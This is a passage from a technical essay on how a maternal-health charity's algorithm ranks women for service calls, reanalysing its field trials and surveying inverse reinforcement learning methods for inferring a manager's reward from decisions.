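More accurate predictions do not always lead to better allocation, because a planner uses them only to rank women. Suppose A's true uplift is 0.30, B's is 0.20, and their reward gaps are equal. If a model estimates A's uplift at 0.25, A still gets the call, so the error does not affect the allocation. An estimate of 0.19 would send the call to B. Training for accuracy penalizes the second error more only because it is larger. The resulting model may be less accurate near the cut-off and more accurate about women whom nobody would call anyway.

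Wang, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how to train a network on the decisions that result from its predictions. The network predicts the transition probabilities, which the planner turns into indices and then a call list. The researchers score that list on past records and adjust the network's weights to raise the score. To do this, they need to know how a small change in the weights would affect each later step.

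Two steps made this difficult. The first was picking the top K women, which is all or nothing, so a small change in an index usually has no effect and occasionally swaps one woman for another. During training, Wang and colleagues replaced this step with a soft version, in which each woman's probability of being called rises smoothly with her index. The second was computing the index, which programs usually do by repeated search, and a search has no simple derivative. But once the index is known, it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients are the transition probabilities, and these equations give the derivative.

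Scoring a new list on old records also takes some care, because the women in those records were chosen differently. One method the researchers used is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records where the past choices resemble those the new policy would make. In their tests, the two-stage model predicted better, but its call lists scored considerably worse.

Decision-focused learning trains the model for the objective the planner maximises, but it still uses R(s) = s, so it does not correct the mismatch between listening and health. If the reward favours the wrong women, a model trained this way will select those women more reliably.

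### A second look at the second trial

Both trials used standard statistical tests, which assume that observations are independent. They aren't independent here, because a woman gets a call only if her index is high enough relative to everyone else's, so her treatment depends on who else is in her group. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) develops methods that allow for this dependence and applies them to the second trial.

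They also changed the comparison. The original analysis compared whole groups, including the many women who never got a call and whose listening only adds noise. Boehmer and colleagues ran the algorithm on the control group as well, to see whom it would have selected, and compared those women with the ones actually called:

effect per call = (listening of the K women called − listening of the K women who would have been called) ÷ K.

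In simulations, this typically cut the width of the confidence intervals by more than half.

Over the trial's original ten weeks, Boehmer and colleagues could not establish that the two-stage model's calls had a positive effect on average. For the decision-focused model, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was around zero. The effects were clearer among women called early. The decision-focused model's calls had a significant positive effect on women selected in the first week, and the effect remained significant as the researchers added the women selected in each later week up to the fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the women's characteristics, the two-stage model's earliest calls also had a significant effect. Following the women for 25 weeks instead of ten raised the lower bounds of the confidence intervals, which suggests that the effects last.

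The best-targeted calls work, and the average effect shrinks as the call list gets longer. This result is more modest than "31% against 10%", but more useful to a charity with few callers.

### Did more listening improve health?

ARMMAN had reason to expect that it would, because Hegde and Doshi had earlier run a randomised trial of the mMitra messages and reported better knowledge of infant care and an effect on birth weight. But that trial compared women who received the messages with women who did not, and a planner needs to know how a few more weeks of listening affect a woman who is already enrolled.

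*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to find out, with 60,464 women who had registered in late 2022. Among women who later answered a health survey, those who had been selected for a call listened to each of the next 12 messages for an average of 7.4 seconds longer than comparable controls (p < 0.0001), or about a minute and a half longer in total.

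The survey had 20 questions, and the main comparison used 218 pairs of women. The researchers included a woman who had been called only if her listening had risen relative to other women's after the call, and they matched her with a control who did not have to meet this condition. This makes a difference more likely to appear, because a woman whose listening rises may be paying more attention to health advice for other reasons. Even so, the difference in the combined score was not significant (p = 0.13), and it was smaller when they included all the women who had been called. The strongest single result was on how a baby responds when its mother smiles or talks (p = 0.002).

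To settle the question, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) ran the next trial, reported in *Beyond Listenership*, with 34,453 women who registered between October and December 2023, enrolled in three monthly cohorts. Half were eligible for calls from a decision-focused list. For the other half, the researchers recorded whom the algorithm would have chosen, as Boehmer and colleagues had done. Over the eight weeks after the call date, listening fell by 8.5% in the control group and rose by 3.6% among the called women. Interviewers who did not know each woman's group then surveyed about 1,550 of the women who had given birth since the call date.

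The published results cover 22 questions in the first two cohorts. Dasgupta and colleagues present the first three in this table as improvements. The table's other entries are a selection from the remaining 19.

| Question | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth (scored correct if 2.5 or more) | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
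| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Could name the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.473 |
| Knew that a baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |
| Knew how a baby reacts to being talked to | 69.7% | 72.4% | 0.406 |
| Said they had heard the calls regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.663 |

Anyone who tests 22 questions should expect a few low p-values by chance. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, the chance of three or more p-values below 0.10 would be about 38%, and the chance of at least one as low as 0.008 would be about 16%. The main text of the article describes no correction for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.0023 here, and none of the three results meets it. The iron result would not be significant at 5% even if iron had been the only question.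 The result on feeding at night is almost as strong as the iron result, but it favours the women who got no call. The earlier trial's best result, on how babies respond, did not recur on a nearly identical question in the new survey.

Women who were called scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions. This is consistent with a small general benefit, but would be weak evidence for one even if the two groups were otherwise alike.

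The birth-weight score depends on the weight a mother reports, not only on whether she knows it. The scoring accepts only two answers, 2.5 and more than 2.5, presumably in kilograms, so a mother who correctly reports 2.3 gets no credit. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore misread the result when they describe it as a sign that mothers know an important fact about their baby's health. Nearly every woman in both groups said she knew the weight, so the difference between the groups, if real, is mainly in the babies' reported weights. That would matter more for health than a difference in knowledge, but it would need a separate explanation, because better recall could not produce it.

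### Who was left in the comparison

The two groups also went through different filters. The algorithm selected 4,495 women in each. In the treated group, the researchers kept only the 3,469 who answered the service call, which removed 23%. No one had called the controls, so no equivalent filter was possible, and all 4,495 stayed in. (The text of the article mentions about 12,000 calls in total, but the figure of 4,495 fits better with the later counts: the requirement of a birth after the call date then leaves 43% of one group and 42% of the other.)

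A woman who answers a health worker's call probably has easier access to a phone than one who doesn't, and may be more interested in advice, so she might have been more likely to take calcium even without the call. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only women who had answered the survey call, which screens out many hard-to-reach women from both groups, and by matching women on their Whittle indices, which reflect enrolment data and past listening. But two women with the same index can differ in how readily they answer the phone. A safer analysis would keep all the women selected for a health worker's call, whether or not they answered. This would dilute any real effect but preserve the balance that randomisation created.

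In the trial's third cohort, which had more than a third of the registered women, the survey showed no significant difference between the groups. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to women in that cohort listening more than those in the first two, even without calls. The messages repeat important information, so a woman who already hears most of them learns little from hearing more.

This explanation came after the result, but it is reasonable. If it is right, a week of listening is worth less to a woman who has heard many messages than to one who has heard few, but the reward function R(s) = s gives both weeks the same value.

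It is also difficult to validate the proxy with either survey, because the trials randomised calls, and a call can affect health without any change in listening. According to Boehmer and colleagues, service calls also give women information and guidance. A health worker who reminds a mother to take calcium may change what she does even if she never listens to another message. Listening would then be a poor measure of the calls' value.

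Verma and colleagues conclude in their retrospective that the latest research confirmed a direct link from engagement to better health behaviour. They report the three questions that showed improvement but omit the other 19 and the null result in the third cohort. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that listening is a sensible proxy. Advice cannot help people who do not hear it, and the trial by Hegde and Doshi suggests that the messages help. It is still unproven that the extra listening produced by calls also improves health. A new trial could test this by naming one or two health outcomes in advance and analysing all three cohorts together.

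### Whose listening counts

Jain and colleagues' interviews with staff, about low-risk and high-risk mothers getting similar priority, suggest that a week of listening is worth more for some mothers than for others. Even a convincing average effect on health would not rule this out.

ARMMAN measures risk with a score from 0 to 3. A mother gets one point each for having schooling below a set level, having a family income below a set level, and not owning the phone. The charity had found that the score correlates strongly with later health outcomes. In the 2021 records that Jain and colleagues examined, a large share of the calls went to mothers with scores of 0 or 1.

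The engagement figures cannot reveal this problem because they count every prevented drop equally. The index list prevented 622 drops in 2021, and the reduction would be 32.0% whether most of them were among mothers with a score of 0 or mothers with a score of 3. The 2023 health survey, in the trial with 60,464 women, covered only women who met at least one of the three risk conditions. The listening result among its respondents does show that calls help women in this group, but it can't show whether the same calls would have achieved more or less among low-risk women.

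### An audit of health cost as a proxy for health need

A better-known case shows what is needed to detect such a fault from data. Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nurses, appointments and other support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need and automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme.

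The score predicted cost well for both groups, but at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Although the algorithm did not use race as an input, using cost to measure need made patients who received less care appear to need less.

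In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

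Before publication, the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal risk scores, the Black patients in this sample had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. A revised score that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. After publication, Optum, which sells the algorithm, told reporters that predicted cost was only one of many pieces of information meant to be used in selecting patients, along with the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

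The hospital's algorithm ranked people by how much care they were expected to use, without estimating how much the programme would help them. Predicting illness instead of cost finds sicker patients, but not necessarily the ones who would benefit most. ARMMAN's planner, by contrast, does estimate the effect of a call, and its weakness is how it values that effect.

In both cases, people found the problem by checking something the algorithm did not optimise. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results and diagnoses for the same patients whose costs the algorithm predicted. ARMMAN has little comparable information. Its phone system records listening for every woman, but health workers have to collect health outcomes by survey and can reach only a minority of the women. But the charity has a risk score for every woman, so it can check at any time how its calls are distributed by risk.

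### Two verdicts on the same trial

A hypothetical trial extends the example of the two mothers to 1,000 women like A, 1,000 women like B and 1,000 calls. None of the women is listening at the start. Under one list all the calls go to the women like A, and under the other they all go to the women like B. The invented uplifts are the same as before (0.30 and 0.20).

| What is counted one week later | Calls to the A's | Calls to the B's |
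|---|---|---|
| Extra women listening | 300 | 200 |
| The same, with high-risk women counted twice | 300 | 400 |
| Extra check-ups attended | 15 | 40 |

The last row uses the check-up effects assumed earlier, 5 percentage points for A and 20 for B.

A trial that counts listeners would favour the first list, and a larger trial would make that result more certain. The result is evidence about what the calls do, which reasoning about priorities can't provide. But the first two rows come from the same data, and the choice between them depends on how much a high-risk woman's listening should count, which a larger sample can't show.

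The third row requires new data, which a trial can provide if it tracks whether the women go to the clinic. If attendance rose most under the list that did worse on listening, ARMMAN would know that listening was a misleading proxy. It would still have to decide whether a check-up for B should count for more than a check-up for A.

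## How a reward is inferred from decisions

The first inverse reinforcement learning methods assumed that the expert never makes mistakes. Later methods allow for mistakes, so they need a rule for how often the expert picks the worse option. Most use the same formula, which an economist had already used in the 1980s to study when a bus company replaced its engines.

### Inequalities that make the expert optimal

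In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first suppose that the researcher knows the expert's whole policy. Call the action that it takes in each state a₁. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the expert's policy continues forever. Each line therefore requires the expected value of next week's state to be at least as high under the expert's action as under the other action.

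If an expert looks one week ahead and always calls B when neither mother is listening, then 0.20 r_B ≥ 0.30 r_A, where r_A and r_B are the two reward gaps. B's gap must therefore be at least 1.5 times A's.

Gaps of zero also pass, because the gaps only need to be at least zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it is a valid but useless solution in every problem.

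Ng and Russell score the rewards that satisfy the inequalities and choose the one with the highest score. The score is the margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best action, added up over states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. They also cap the rewards, since doubling them all would double the margin. Linear programming solves this problem quickly.

The remedy gives an answer, but part of it comes from the tie-breaking rule and not from the expert. Suppose that the two gaps may lie anywhere between 0 and 3. The method then maximises

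0.20 r_B − 0.30 r_A − λ(r_A + r_B).

For any λ below 0.20, the solution is r_B = 3 and r_A = 0. The method assigns no value to A's listening, even though the expert has shown only that B comes first. For λ above 0.20, the method again gives the useless solution, in which both gaps are zero.

Komanduru and Honorio account for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Suppose the inferred gap is 1.6 for B and 1 for A. If B's uplift is really 0.15, her index is 0.24, and a planner using the correct uplifts would call A, contrary to the expert. They therefore look for the smallest reward that makes every margin at least 1, a requirement that also excludes the zero reward. They prove that this reward makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities if the errors in the estimated coefficients are at most half the margin that some reward of total size 1 can achieve. If no reward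 makes the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative, no such margin exists, and even a tiny error can leave the zero reward as the only solution.

Researchers seldom know an expert's whole policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only a sample of the expert's trajectories, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains it in plain terms. The algorithm starts with a random policy, finds feature weights under which the expert does better than that policy, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the set of policies that the expert must outperform. Suitable weights therefore become harder to find with each round.

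### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept this loop but gave up on finding the true reward. They assume the weighted sum of features described earlier, shortened here to R(s) = w·φ(s). For any policy π, let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature. The value of the policy is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same totals have the same value, whatever the weights are. If the totals of a learned policy lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, then

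|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ε

for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The planner can do almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standards without knowing what those standards are.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is no more than ε.
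4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for these weights.
5. Compute its totals, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and calculate how many trajectories are enough. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible total), about 1,750 trajectories guarantee a 95% probability of success. This is a worst-case figure, but a call programme may produce only one trajectory for each group of mothers. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, performance falls roughly in proportion to the error.

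When the algorithm finishes, either a person inspects the collection of policies and picks an acceptable one, or the algorithm mixes several by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout.

In the ten-week example, a mixture can satisfy this guarantee and still risk an outcome the manager would never have allowed. Suppose the manager calls B in eight weeks and A in two, which gives A 4.6 expected weeks of listening and B 2.6. A mixture that gives B all ten calls with probability 0.8 and A all ten with probability 0.2 has the same expected totals, so it satisfies the guarantee. But it leaves a one-in-five chance that B gets no call for ten weeks.

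### A probability for every reward

The methods so far return one answer even when the evidence fits many. They also handle mistakes badly. If the manager sometimes calls A and sometimes B in the same situation, and both choices have to be optimal, then 0.20 r_B must equal 0.30 r_A, whether the choices split eight to two or five to five.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior, which gives each possible reward function a probability before anyone has seen the decisions. Each decision then raises the probability of the rewards that make it likely. This requires a formula for how likely a decision is, and theirs is

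P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a, R)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(s, a′, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Q is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β is the choice sharpness. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert comes ever closer to always taking the best action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy stays the same over time and that the expert isn't experimenting, so the probabilities of separate decisions can be multiplied.

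In the two-mothers example, suppose A's gap is 1, β is 10, and B's gap is 1, 2 or 3 with equal prior probability.

| B's gap | Chance that the expert calls B | Probability at the start | After one call to B | After eight calls to B and two to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 33.3% | 13.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 73% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 33.3% | 48.8% | 20.5% |

A single call to B favours the largest gap. The two calls to A are then strong evidence against that gap, because an expert with it would call A only about once in 20 weeks.

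Real problems have too many possible rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm therefore draws a sample of them by a random walk.

1. Pick a random reward function on a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward, and update the policy if it is not.
4. Divide the probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Move if the ratio is 1 or more, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
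5. Repeat from step 2.

After enough steps, the walk visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its probability. Neighbouring rewards usually have the same optimal policy or a very similar one, which saves much of the computing, but finding the optimal policy is still the slow part. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a sampler called ValueWalk that moves among action values instead of rewards. The rewards are then easy to compute by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value.

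A planner needs one reward function to act on, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best choice is the average over the distribution, which can differ from the most probable reward. If B's gap is 1 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, a planner using the most probable value calls A. The average is 1.9, which gives B an index of 0.38 against A's 0.30. Calling B is right because not calling her would lose a lot of reward if her gap is 4.

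They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, which finds the most probable reward for a perfect expert when the prior favours rewards close to zero. The penalty λ in effect serves as this prior.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts. One expert was still learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither chose by the exponential formula that the method assumes, which makes the test fairer. The inferred rewards were still substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value.

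### The two mothers worked backwards

With only two options, the formula can run in reverse. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of β times the difference in value, so

β(0.20 r_B − 0.30 r_A) = ln[P(call B) ÷ P(call A)].

Suppose that the manager calls B 80% of the time when neither mother is listening. The right-hand side is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386. With β = 10 and r_A = 1, this becomes 2r_B − 3 = 1.386, and r_B is about 2.19. To judge from her choices, the manager values B's listening a little more than twice as highly as A's. (That depends on the assumed β: at β = 5 the answer would be 2.89.)

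The estimate of r_B is more precise when it is based on more decisions. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.9 to 2.4 if the 80% comes from 100 decisions, but roughly 1.4 to 3.0 if it comes from ten. The wider interval includes values below 1.5, at which a planner would call A.

The calculation also assumes that the manager looks only one week ahead. With the retention rates from the earlier example, where B keeps listening for longer once she has started, the full index is 0.37 times the gap for A and 0.64 times the gap for B. If the manager ranks mothers in this way, the same 80% gives

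10(0.64 r_B − 0.37) = 1.386,

and r_B is about 0.79. The same decisions now suggest that she values B's listening slightly less than A's, and calls B mostly because the effect of the call lasts. Anyone who infers a reward has to decide how far ahead the expert is planning, and in this case the decision reverses the conclusion about whose listening matters more.

### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) returns to matching feature totals and removes the ambiguity. Many ways of behaving can produce the expert's totals, such as the ten-week mixture that leaves one mother without calls. Among the probability distributions over behaviour that match the totals, the method chooses the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference that the totals do not require.

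In the ten-week example, the mixture that picks one mother at the start has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Choosing B with probability 0.8 separately each week gives the same expected totals but has an entropy of 7.2 bits, the maximum for those totals. Choosing separately each week is also much closer to what the manager did.

The general solution takes a few lines. Let ζ be a path, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, f_ζ its feature totals, and f̃ the expert's average totals. The task is to maximise

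−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

while keeping Σ P(ζ)f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Give the first condition the multipliers θ and the second the multiplier κ, and set the derivative for each path to zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + κ = 0.

This rearranges to

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) ÷ Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ).

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·f_ζ is the total reward of path ζ. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. There is no separate β, because θ already includes it.

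It remains to find θ. The average log-likelihood of the expert's paths is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is Σ exp(θ·f_ζ)f_ζ ÷ Z(θ), which is the model's own expected totals. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ)f_ζ,

the expert's feature totals minus the model's. If the expert accumulates more of some feature than the model does, its weight should go up. When the two sets of totals agree, the gradient is zero and the likelihood is at its peak, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. Where actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no lesser peaks at which the search could get stuck.

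Listing every path would take too long, since their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ziebart and colleagues work with states instead.

1. Choose starting weights θ and compute the reward r(s) of each state.
2. Set Z(s) = 1 for every state. Then work backwards from the last step, repeatedly computing Z(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s)) Z(s′) for each action and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a).
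3. Compute the probability of each action as Z(s, a) ÷ Z(s).
4. Work forwards from the starting state with these probabilities to find how often the model expects to visit each state.
5. Multiply the visits by the features of each state to get the model's totals.
6. Subtract these from the expert's totals, move θ in the direction of the difference, and repeat from step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

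The ten-week example can be followed by hand if each call counts at its expected effect. A's weight stays fixed at 10 (a gap of 1 times a β of 10). B's weight also starts at 10 and moves by five times the difference at each step. The manager's total for B is 2.60 weeks of listening.

| Step | B's gap | Model's share of calls to B | Model's weeks of listening for B | Manager minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
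| Start | 1.00 | 27% | 1.54 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 52% | 2.03 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 65% | 2.31 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 72% | 2.43 | 0.17 |
| End | 2.19 | 80% | 2.60 | 0.00 |

The result is the same 2.19 as before, because a sequence of separate weekly choices has the same odds under both formulas.

The formulas can give different probabilities when one choice leads to further choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, where one route branches off at the first junction and the other two separate later. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. A formula that compares actions one junction at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gives 50% to the first route and 25% to each of the others. It favours the route with fewer junctions even though all three are equally good. This bias should largely disappear in a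 programme that makes the same number of calls every week, because the number of possible call lists is always the same.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each road segment by features such as road type, speed and number of lanes. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

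| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin over other routes | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action formula, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better on both measures, though it led the action-by-action formula by only one or two percentage points. The test measures prediction, and it can't show that the model recovered the drivers' true weights because nobody knew what those were.

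A road network is also an easy case because the outcome of each action is certain, so a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method relies on an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues say assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Step 2 averages exp(value) over the possible outcomes, which gives too much weight to high-value outcomes. An action that leads to a value of 0 or 4 with equal chances scores ln[(1 + e⁴) ÷ 2], or 3.3, so it ranks above an action that always leads to a value of 3, although its average value is only 2. This matters in a call programme because a call to B raises her chance of listening only from 0.10 to 0.30, and most of what happens next is due to chance.

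The later maximum causal entropy method, the subject of *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), solves this problem. It measures only the entropy of the expert's choices, given what the expert could know at the time, and averages the values themselves over the outcomes. The ten-week calculation above uses this method.

### Bus engines in Madison

Economists had reached almost the same model two decades earlier. John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An old engine costs more to maintain and may break down on the road, while a new one is a large upfront expense. Rust used about ten years of mileage and replacement records to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs.

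The state x is the mileage since the last replacement. Each action a has an immediate payoff u(x, a), which is minus the cost of maintenance or of a new engine. Zurcher also knew things that the records left out, such as how an engine sounded that month. Rust represented these by adding a random term to each action's payoff, drawn independently each time from an extreme value distribution. With this distribution, the probability of each action takes the logit form:

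P(a | x) = exp(v(x, a)) ÷ Σ exp(v(x, a′)),

where

v(x, a) = u(x, a) + γE[V(x′)] and V(x) = ln Σ exp(v(x, a)),

leaving out a constant. Here x′ is next month's mileage, and the sums run over the two actions.

To compare this with maximum entropy IRL, take the case where outcomes are certain and write V(s) for ln Z(s). Step 2 of the algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues becomes

V(s) = ln Σ exp(r(s) + V(s′)),

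and the probability of each action is its term in this sum divided by the total. Apart from the discount factor, and Rust's payoffs depending on the action as well as the state, the equations are the same. With uncertain outcomes, the causal version averages V(s′) just as Rust does.

The estimation is also similar. Rust first estimated how mileage builds up from month to month. He then searched for the cost parameters that made Zurcher's decisions most likely, solving the equations for V again each time he tried new values.

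The two models explain the randomness differently. For Ramachandran and Amir, a manager who calls A in 20% of weeks is making occasional mistakes, and β measures how far to trust her. In Rust's model she makes no mistakes, and calls A in those weeks because she knows something that is not in the data, perhaps that A's husband has just lost his job. Both accounts lead to r_B = 2.19, and the choice data alone do not show which is right, but the difference matters for the programme. If the calls to A were mistakes, a planner that always calls B improves on the manager, but if they reflected what she knew, that knowledge is lost, and ARMMAN would do better to record it or let her override the list.

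In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) maximise what is essentially the maximum entropy likelihood, and ask under which transition probabilities it is most useful to watch the expert. Their method goes through the available settings in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the setting in which another demonstration would add the most information. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn rewards that worked equally well across settings. They assume that the learner knows how sharp the expert's choices are, and show that a wrong assumption adds an error to the result.

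The same reasoning applies to the two mothers. The information that one decision gives about r_B is

(0.20β)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the manager calls B. With β at 10, this is 0.64 when p is 80% and only 0.04 when p is 99%, so estimating r_B as precisely in the second case would take 16 times as many decisions. Close calls are the most informative. ARMMAN cannot change how mothers respond to calls in order to create them, but it could show the manager invented pairs of mothers whose uplifts make the choice difficult. Her answers would be cheap to collect, though they might differ from what she does in a real week.

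### The cost of many recipients

Most of these methods compute a value for every state, again and again. If there are too many states for that, one can learn from samples. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks against each other. One is a policy π that produces decisions. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a decision came from the expert:

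D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)],

where f is a learned score. The policy trains to produce decisions with high scores, and the discriminator trains to tell them from the expert's. If training succeeds, the two become indistinguishable, and f is then the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities. Fu and his co-authors split f into a reward and a second term for the difference in long-run value between one state and the next. The method never has to compute Z(θ), so it can handle problems such as simulated robots, whose states are continuous. But Jain and colleagues note that such methods are known not to scale beyond tens of agents.

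The weekly budget makes it harder to infer a reward when there are many recipients. Rust could treat each of Zurcher's buses separately because replacing one engine did not prevent Zurcher from replacing another. But a call to B leaves one fewer call for everybody else, so the probability that the manager calls her depends on the states of all the mothers. An ordinary IRL algorithm therefore has to consider the joint states that the Whittle index avoids, and there are Mᴺ of them for N recipients with M states each.

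Twenty mothers, each in one of two states, have about a million possible joint states. With three calls a week, there are 1,140 possible call lists, so each gradient step requires evaluating more than a billion combinations of state and action. Data can also be a constraint. Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee requires a number of observations that grows at least with the square of the number of states, unless the method uses the fact that each mother's listening changes independently of the others'.

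Jain and colleagues measured the computing time of two existing methods, maximum entropy IRL and a fast Bayesian method that finds only the most probable reward, on problems with two states per arm. Both slowed down exponentially as arms were added and became unusable beyond six. Six arms have only 64 joint states, so the low limit is probably due in part to the software, which came from existing libraries. Better code would help only up to a point, because each added arm doubles the number of joint states. Ziebart and colleagues' model of the Pittsburgh road network, which they described as the largest IRL problem to date by amount of demonstration data, had just over 300,000 states. Eighteen mothers, with two states each, already have 262,144 joint states. They can also move from almost any joint state to any other within a week, whereas a taxi can reach only a few road segments from the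 one it is on. Jain and colleagues' own algorithm, WHIRL, can handle thousands of mothers only because it works with each mother's Whittle index.

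## What expert decisions cannot reveal

More decisions make an inferred reward more precise, but even an endless record would not fully determine the reward, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour and the manager's choices reflect her beliefs about calls as well as her values. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

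Besides adding constants and rescaling everyone's rewards together, there is a third change that leaves decisions as they were, called potential shaping, and it is harder to spot. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the reward may depend on this week's state s, the decision a and next week's state s′. The potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Entering a state with a high potential adds a bonus to the reward, which is subtracted again a week later. Over the whole future, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no decision can change.

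This example considers only B and uses a discount factor of 0.9. When she is not listening, her chance of listening next week is 0.10 without a call and 0.30 with one. When she is listening, we assume the chance is 0.90 either way. We give listening a potential of 5.26 and not listening a potential of 0, and average the potential over next week's state.

| B's state and the decision | Original reward | Shaped reward |
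|---|---|---|
| Not listening, no call | 0 | 0.47 |
| Not listening, call | 0 | 1.42 |
| Listening, call or no call | 1 | 0 |

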